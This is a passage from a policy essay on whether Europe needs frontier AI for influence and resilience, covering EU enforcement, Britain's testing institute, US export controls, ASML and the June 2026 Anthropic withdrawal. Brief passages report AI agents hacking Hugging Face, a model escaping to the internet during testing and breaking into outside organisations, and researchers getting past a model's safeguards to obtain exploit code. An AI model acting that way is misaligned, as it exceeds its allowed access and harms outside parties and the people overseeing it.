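2. The behaviour of foreign developers everywhere, including how they train and test models in their own laboratories.
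3. International agreements, such as a shared speed limit or a ban on some uses of AI.

A government can have one of these kinds of influence without the others. The EU, Britain, the United States and China have very different amounts of domestic AI, so comparing them gives some idea of what each kind requires.

### Who signed the code of practice

On paper, the AI Act gives the EU influence over the rules inside Europe, and its voluntary code of practice was an early test of how seriously developers take that influence. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Meta's Joel Kaplan had said in July 2025 that the code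 created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

The American companies signed the EU code of practice against the wishes of their own government. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing them to sign. The companies also had a reason to sign, since signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission got most of the leading American developers to sign when no European company had a model close to theirs. This is good evidence that Europe can set rules for its own market without strong AI, but weaker evidence that the companies changed what they do, because some of them had already published their own safety policies.

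The Chinese absences point to a limit of market power. The Commission can threaten a developer's European sales, but it can't recall copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models already on thousands of private machines.

### What the Commission has enforced

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that companies face fines for incomplete or misleading answers, and that the office can go on to request a model's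 source code.

The harder test came in the summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

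Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. After four months of enforcement, the Commission has issued only letters and warnings, though four months is a short time for a regulator.

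These investigations could determine how far European law applies to foreign laboratories. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Commission can also point out that providers of the most advanced models have some duties that begin during development. If the Commission wins, it will have some influence over how American companies test models in California; otherwise, its influence will mostly be limited to finished products.

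The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the staff. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Such checks require technical skill, though not necessarily a European frontier model.

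American retaliation may be a bigger obstacle than staffing. Stan (2026) recalls in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google. A European frontier model would not remove that threat, because tariffs would fall on cars and machinery.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has a much smaller market than the EU and no law like the AI Act, and its best-known AI developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google. Yet its AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has tested leading American models, sometimes before their release. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute unreleased safeguards and versions of its models that refuse very few requests, so that the institute's staff could look for ways to misuse them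 in biology. The staff reported more than a dozen weaknesses and OpenAI fixed some of them, which made the product safer everywhere OpenAI sells it.

The companies cooperate partly because the institute is useful to them. It employs people who have worked at frontier companies, and it can draw on the British state's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. It also can't fine anyone, so a company risks little by letting it in. But a company can end the arrangement when it likes, or choose what to show the institute.

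The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's model with the strongest hacking abilities, only in September 2026, after lengthy negotiations (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). A US export order that had cut the agency off in June caused some of the delay (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The EU's usual leverage, the threat to block sales, was also weak because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a limited number of approved organisations and was not seeking wider sales.

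Britain is an imperfect example of influence without strong AI. DeepMind is based in London, which helps explain why so many people there know how to build and test large models. Germany would have to hire such people from elsewhere. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which Britain doesn't control either, have also given the institute access to their models.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants to turn this expertise into influence over international agreements. On 30 November 2026 he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would try to agree during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

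1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute will publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. Two days earlier, he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Few heads of government outside the United States could reach both men by phone in one day, though it is not clear from the calls whether either will do anything differently.

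Burnham had presented Britain as an honest broker in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). That role is easier for a country whose own companies are not in the AI race, and it costs less than building AI infrastructure. The British budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Even the whole sum is little more than a tenth of what one AI gigafactory would cost. However, Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, it will still have no legal power over AI companies.

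Britain has been more successful as a host of AI talks than its lack of frontier companies would suggest. In November 2023 it persuaded the United States, China and the EU to sign a joint declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Six months later, Britain and South Korea got 16 companies, including Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, to promise to publish safety policies for their strongest models. Meta kept that promise, although it later refused to sign the EU's code. But neither document included a penalty for breaking it, and getting signatories to agree to inspections would be much harder.

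### What the United States can demand

The US government can give orders to most of the leading developers before they release a model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. But that same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so companies know they could face similar action if they refuse access.

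This is the best support for Steinmeier's premise. The United States has this power because the companies have their headquarters and most of their staff and data centres there. Europe would get the same power over a European frontier company, but not over OpenAI or Anthropic. Europe would also learn sooner what such models can do, which would help its regulators ask foreign developers better questions, though it could not order those developers to answer before release.

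Washington also has great influence over international agreements, and at present it mostly uses it to prevent them. Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Commission had already tried and failed to win him over. It now hopes that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress will help, and it is pursuing the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

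An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the companies it needs to cover. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including Germany and China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused, and American developers made no obvious changes afterwards.

The Commission's failure with Trump fits Steinmeier's view that Europe is too weak in AI for others to listen. But Trump objects to the rules themselves, and it isn't clear that he would accept them from a Europe with better models. He might well see that Europe as a competitor trying to slow American companies down.

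### What China has got from Washington

If strong models give a government a say over the rules, China should have a considerable one, because its best open-weight model was only three months behind the American frontier in December. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI but reached no agreement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the two governments' most important agreement on AI, but China's nuclear arsenal explains it better than its models do, since DeepSeek did not release the model that made it famous until two months later.

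The talks have continued as Chinese models have improved. The planned hotline for AI incidents makes sense only with a country whose AI could cause a serious incident. According to Reuters, Chinese officials in July 2026 defended distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as a standard technique. In September US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Beijing could put its case to Washington directly but didn't change the American position.

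China has had more success with export controls, legal limits on who abroad may receive certain goods, software or services. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its fairly advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argued that a ban would only help Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, so Chinese technical strength probably played some part in the decision.

Two months earlier, China had won a concession from the United States by using its control over rare earths rather than AI. These metals go into magnets, motors and weapons, and China refines most of the supply. After China announced strict controls on exporting them, the two governments agreed on a truce within weeks, faster than Washington has responded to any Chinese language model. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to the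 subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

China's strength in AI also makes Washington less willing to accept limits. In early November Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. No slowdown would last without China, so Beijing has something close to a veto over one, but that doesn't mean it could get an agreement.

### ASML and the machines behind the chips

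Europe also controls a bottleneck in chip production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine costs around 200 million euros or more. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, could not produce its newest chips without them. German companies supply critical parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf.

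So far this position has mainly served American policy. After pressure from Washington, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship one of these machines to China lapse in 2019, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some less advanced machines. These decisions made it harder for China to produce AI chips and helped protect the American lead. The Dutch government apparently asked for no say over AI rules in return, and the EU has not used ASML's exports to bargain with American AI developers.

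There are several reasons why Europe would struggle to use ASML in this way:

* The Dutch government, not the Commission, grants the export licences. Dutch workers and shareholders would bear most of the cost of a threat that was meant to help all of Europe.
* ASML depends on the United States too. Its light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego, and Washington claims control over some foreign machines with American parts.
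* A ban would hit chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea long before it hit OpenAI. Machines already in use would keep running, at least until they needed ASML's engineers and spare parts.
* Europe needs the chips as well, for cars and hospitals as much as for AI.

The threat is also far too large for most of what Europe would want from it. Nobody would believe that the Netherlands would stop the world's supply of advanced chips because a developer refused to share its test results. Europe might be more credible if it offered to help verify an international agreement on compute, since ASML knows where its machines are and could help governments track who can make advanced chips.

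Through ASML, Europe already leads the world in one technology that AI needs, but this has given it very little influence over AI. That should worry supporters of catching up, because a European frontier company might bring just as little influence if national governments disagreed about how to use it or feared American retaliation.

### Where a frontier model would help

Europe doesn't need strong AI of its own to set rules inside Europe. The companies that signed the code and answered the Commission's letters want European customers. A European model could still help by making Europe's threat to withdraw an American model from its market more believable, because customers would have something to switch to. For most of them, a model six months behind the frontier would be good enough.

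A government seems able to affect how foreign developers behave everywhere only if it has jurisdiction over them or skills they find useful. A European frontier company would not give Europe jurisdiction over foreign companies, but it would help with skills, because people who had trained large models there could later work for the AI Office or a testing institute. Britain found enough such people, but it had DeepMind nearby. It is unclear whether a country without a strong developer could build an equally good institute.

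The best argument for a frontier model concerns international agreements, because the parties need the consent of anyone who could overtake them. Suppose the leading developers agree to advance at half their previous speed. An outsider that is L months behind and advances at r times the leaders' old speed would catch up after

L / (r − 0.5) months

A Chinese developer three months behind would catch up in six months if it moved at the leaders' old speed (r = 1). A European developer six months behind would need a year at that speed, or two years at three quarters of it. If it were two years behind, it would need eight years at the slower speed. So a slowdown of a year or two has to include China, and might have to include Europe even at its present distance from the frontier.

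But the leaders might ask Europe only to sign the terms, not to help write them. European governments could also promise to restrain their developers by law, but the more the leaders trusted that promise, the less they would need to offer in return. Europe would get the most attention by seeming ready to race, which is awkward for a government that wants stricter rules.

The cases are too few to show whether Europe would gain more than this. Only the United States and China have companies at or near the frontier, and both are also nuclear powers with enormous economies. They also dominate talks on trade and climate, where their AI models are irrelevant. No middle-sized power has ever had a frontier company under its own control.

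The Manchester Compact may soon provide better evidence. If the G20 adopts it with real checks on developers, Britain will have shaped an international agreement without a frontier AI company of its own, and Steinmeier's premise will look much weaker. If the G20 doesn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because Trump opposes strong rules whoever proposes them.

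## What Europe can refuse and what dependence costs

Even if strong AI brings Europe little say over the rules, the headline on dpa-AFX's report suggests another reason to build it, which is that Europe can't do without AI. Whether that is true depends on what Europe would be refusing. "Saying no to AI" could mean four things:

1. Banning particular uses of AI.
2. Not adopting AI widely in companies and public offices.
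3. Not building frontier models.
4. Keeping foreign models out of Europe.

### Banning particular uses

Europe already bans some uses of AI. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited companies from indiscriminately collecting photos of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It also prohibits them from using AI to read the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may score people on their social behaviour and punish them for it in unrelated areas of life. Police may not predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow cases, such as searching for a kidnapped child.

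These bans cost the European economy little, because few European companies made money from such systems. They are harder to enforce against companies abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces and sells searches of them to police forces. The Dutch data protection authority fined it 30.5 million euros under the GDPR in September 2024, but Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. Europe can stop its own police from using Clearview's database, but it has not managed to have Europeans' photos removed from it.

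### Doing without AI at work

No European government wants companies to avoid AI, but most companies did not use it in 2025. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports Eurostat's latest figures, which show that 20 percent of companies with at least ten employees used AI, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. The share ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to 5.2 percent in Romania.

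German companies seem to have adopted AI quickly since then. In September 2026, 57 percent used it, almost three times as many as two years earlier, according to Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). Bitkom usually leaves out companies with fewer than 20 employees, which use AI less, so its figure isn't comparable with Eurostat's. Most companies using AI told Bitkom that it had made them more competitive, but one company in three saw AI as a threat to its existence.

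Measured productivity gains from AI are smaller than enthusiasts suggest. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues followed 5,172 customer service workers at a software company and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15 percent more problems per hour, with beginners gaining the most. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations and found that chatbots saved users only about 3 percent of their time and had no measurable effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. The best evidence for Europe as a whole is probably *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), in which Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues examined more than 12,000 European companies and estimated that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4 percent on average.

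These findings allow a rough estimate of what refusing AI would cost. Suppose companies that produce 40 percent of the EU's output could each raise their output by 4 percent with AI, but choose not to adopt it. The EU would forgo 1.6 percent of its output, or nearly 300 billion euros a year in an economy of about 18 trillion. That would hurt, but Europe could live with it. The cost is likely to grow, however, because all three studies rely on data from models much weaker than today's, and competitors in other countries would use the newer ones.

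Doing without AI also doesn't stop other people from using it against Europe, and a hospital that doesn't use AI is just as exposed to these attacks. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is roughly eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, and AI probably played a part in many of the attacks.

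The British agency added that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but of the same kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Most organisations therefore need updates and backups more urgently than they need AI. Strong models are most useful for finding unknown flaws before attackers do.

### Leaving frontier models to others

Europe already lacks frontier models of its own, though not by choice. Not building them saves tens of billions of euros but leaves Europe with fewer people who know how to train large models and no authority over the companies that train them.

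Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should spend the money. She recommends smaller models that need less electricity and fewer machines, and alliances with like-minded countries, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. She questions paying for an all-out race if the gap in capability is only a few percentage points. Her argument is good for most office work but weaker for cybersecurity, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that the others miss.

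### Keeping foreign models out

Governments can block a foreign AI service. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there from 31 March to 28 April 2023, until the company added privacy notices and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. In a later paper, with data on more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, they found less dramatic effects. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly did more and better work. Four weeks without an early chatbot evidently did little harm, but Italian companies hadn't yet built much on it.

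Blocking is less effective against open-weight models. Italy also blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but anyone there could still download the weights and run them. Europe could ban the sale of products built on such models, which would prevent most commercial use.

A general ban on American models would be far more expensive now than in 2023. American providers extended their lead among German companies in 2026, while hardly any companies used Chinese applications, according to Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026). In Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), 96 percent of companies said they would prefer AI from Germany. But 64 percent would not accept any drawbacks to get it, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026), and a ban would force those drawbacks on them.

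Europe can therefore refuse particular uses of AI and choose not to build frontier models, with disadvantages it already bears. It could legally refuse the other two as well, but the disadvantages would be large and growing. The headline is most plausible if it means that keeping AI out of Europe's economy would do too much damage. That is a reason to use AI, but it is a reason to build AI only if foreign suppliers are unreliable.

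### The withdrawal of June 2026

The best evidence that they might be came from Washington. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Fable 5, for general customers, had safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.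 Its weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

European customers lost access that night along with Americans. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that researchers had been studying Fable 5, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it (quoted in Rennolds, 2026, *Wake-up call*). They can't have depended on it much, because it had been out for only three days. The damage would have been much greater if Washington had withdrawn an older model that a hospital already used to run its paperwork. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and that its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year.

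On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it is right, Washington withdrew the models over a capability that attackers could get elsewhere.

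To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming, so Europeans got back a slightly more restrictive product. Anthropic says it worked on this with the US government and partners including Amazon, but names no European authority. In this small but clear example of what Steinmeier seems to fear, an American company and its government agreed on how a model should behave, and European users had to accept the result.

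### Whether Washington was aiming at Europe

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with the many European politicians who thought that the United States had used a "kill switch", a means of cutting foreigners off from a technology they depend on. In *The Anthropic episode*, he writes that American officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone within ninety minutes. When the company didn't comply, they needed a legal tool that took effect immediately. Export controls cover foreigners' access to technology, but offer no obvious basis for stopping Americans from using an American model at home. On this view, the order singled out foreigners because export controls apply to foreigners' access, and the officials were content for Americans to lose access too.

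This account is convincing for 12 June but less so for the end of the month. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September. So nationality did matter when the government decided who could have the model again.

Others doubt that security was the main motive. In *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5*, Anselm Küsters of cep, a German think tank, calls the technical justification "flimsy" because all leading models are vulnerable to such techniques. He argues that the standard is a political tool if Washington applies it selectively. The Trump administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of Anthropic's models. The motive makes little practical difference to a European customer, since a dispute between an American company and its government can interrupt service as easily as one between Washington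 and Europe.

### What Europeans concluded

The European Commission reacted cautiously. On 14 June a spokesman said it was examining the consequences for European users and that such restrictions should not discriminate against partners (News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026)). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). The Commission could only make requests, because under European law it cannot force an American company to serve Europeans against an American order.

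National politicians were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned of "a nation that can be unplugged overnight", and Geert Wilders, the leader of the Dutch far right, wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back. Both called for stronger AI at home. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026).

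Hosting would help only if the company came under European instead of American control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that keeping data and compute on French soil may help in negotiations but would not stop Washington from cutting off an American service. The council, which advises the French government, wants Europe to develop its own frontier models, using part of the capacity of public supercomputers such as JUPITER. It also sees a chance to recruit foreign researchers whom the order locked out of their own employers' models.

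The Commission had published a plan nine days before the order. Among other measures, it proposed a law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and it put total investment at 422 billion euros over a decade without saying who would pay. Nolan reports that only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

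Companies changed their minds more slowly. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously before, but that most executives he spoke to still put cost and performance first. He advises companies to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and to reduce their most critical dependencies while alternatives mature.

### Remedies for dependence

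The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* shows that researchers in Germany and Britain disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of Oxford thinks Europe cannot compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy offers a useful test for both proposals by defining sovereignty as the ability to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, which doesn't require self-sufficiency.

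| Remedy | What still works after an American cut-off | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| European frontier model | The model and its successors | Supply of American chips, dependence on one company |
| Open-weight model on European machines | The downloaded version | Future versions, tasks that need the frontier |
| Contracts with several suppliers | Any supplier outside the order | An order that covers all American suppliers |
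| Guaranteed compute | The machines | Access to closed models, replacement chips |

#### Open-weight models

Downloading a model is the cheapest way to pass Holz's test, and nobody in Washington or Beijing can withdraw the model afterwards. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has slightly more memory than that. Such a server costs roughly 300,000 to 400,000 euros. A large hospital group could afford two and use them to keep essential work going.

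The best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December, which is good enough for most of that work. But it is Chinese, and German companies hardly use Chinese AI even when they can run it themselves. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen also warns that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their weights. Mistral's open model reduces this risk, which is a decent reason to support the company even if it never reaches the frontier.

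#### Several suppliers

In June a second supplier would have been enough, because the order covered only Anthropic. But suppliers from the same country share a risk. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance per year of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 2 percent chance that Washington cuts off all of them. A customer with one American supplier has a chance of losing service of

1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9%

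Adding a second American supplier reduces the 6.9 percent risk to about 2.2 percent, and a third reduces it only to 2.0 percent, because neither helps against a general order. If the customer instead adds an open-weight model on its own machines, which has a 5 percent chance of failure, the risk that both fail is 6.9% × 0.05, or about 0.3 percent. The numbers are invented and the calculation treats the failures as independent, but it shows why the second supplier should come from outside the United States.

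A contract doesn't change this, because an American company will obey an American export order whatever it has promised a European customer. Röttger's trade threats are meant to make such an order costly for Washington. They would work better against a long ban than against a sudden one.

#### Guaranteed compute

European-owned data centres give customers somewhere to run an open-weight or European model in an emergency, but they don't help anyone who needs a closed American model. The French council also warns that new data centres in France could mainly serve American technology companies. Governments could prevent this by requiring operators to reserve part of their capacity for European users in return for subsidies or grid connections.

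#### A European frontier model

Of these remedies, only a frontier model would replace everything Europe lost in June. Full replacement matters most to people who defend networks. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that network defenders and operators of essential services need viable alternatives because Washington can act alone. Almost everyone else could manage in an emergency with a model that was some months old.

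Relying on a European supplier is also risky for other Europeans. In March 2020 Germany banned exports of medical masks, including to Italy, where hospitals were running out, and lifted the ban only after about two weeks. A French government might likewise reserve a scarce French model for French users in a crisis. Hein wants several European providers in case companies stop publishing their weights. That would reduce this risk too, but Europe can hardly afford even one frontier provider.

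### American chips

All four remedies need chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those used for AI in Europe. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including 17 of the 27 EU members, such as Poland and Austria. Germany and France were exempt. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply.

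A chip embargo would take effect more slowly than the June order, which cut off Anthropic's customers the same evening. Chips that Europeans own keep running without the manufacturer's permission, though they fail occasionally and fall behind newer ones within about five years. Europe would have time to negotiate, look for other suppliers and ration what it had. It could also threaten to withhold ASML's machines, a threat that would be more believable in response to an embargo than in a dispute over test results.
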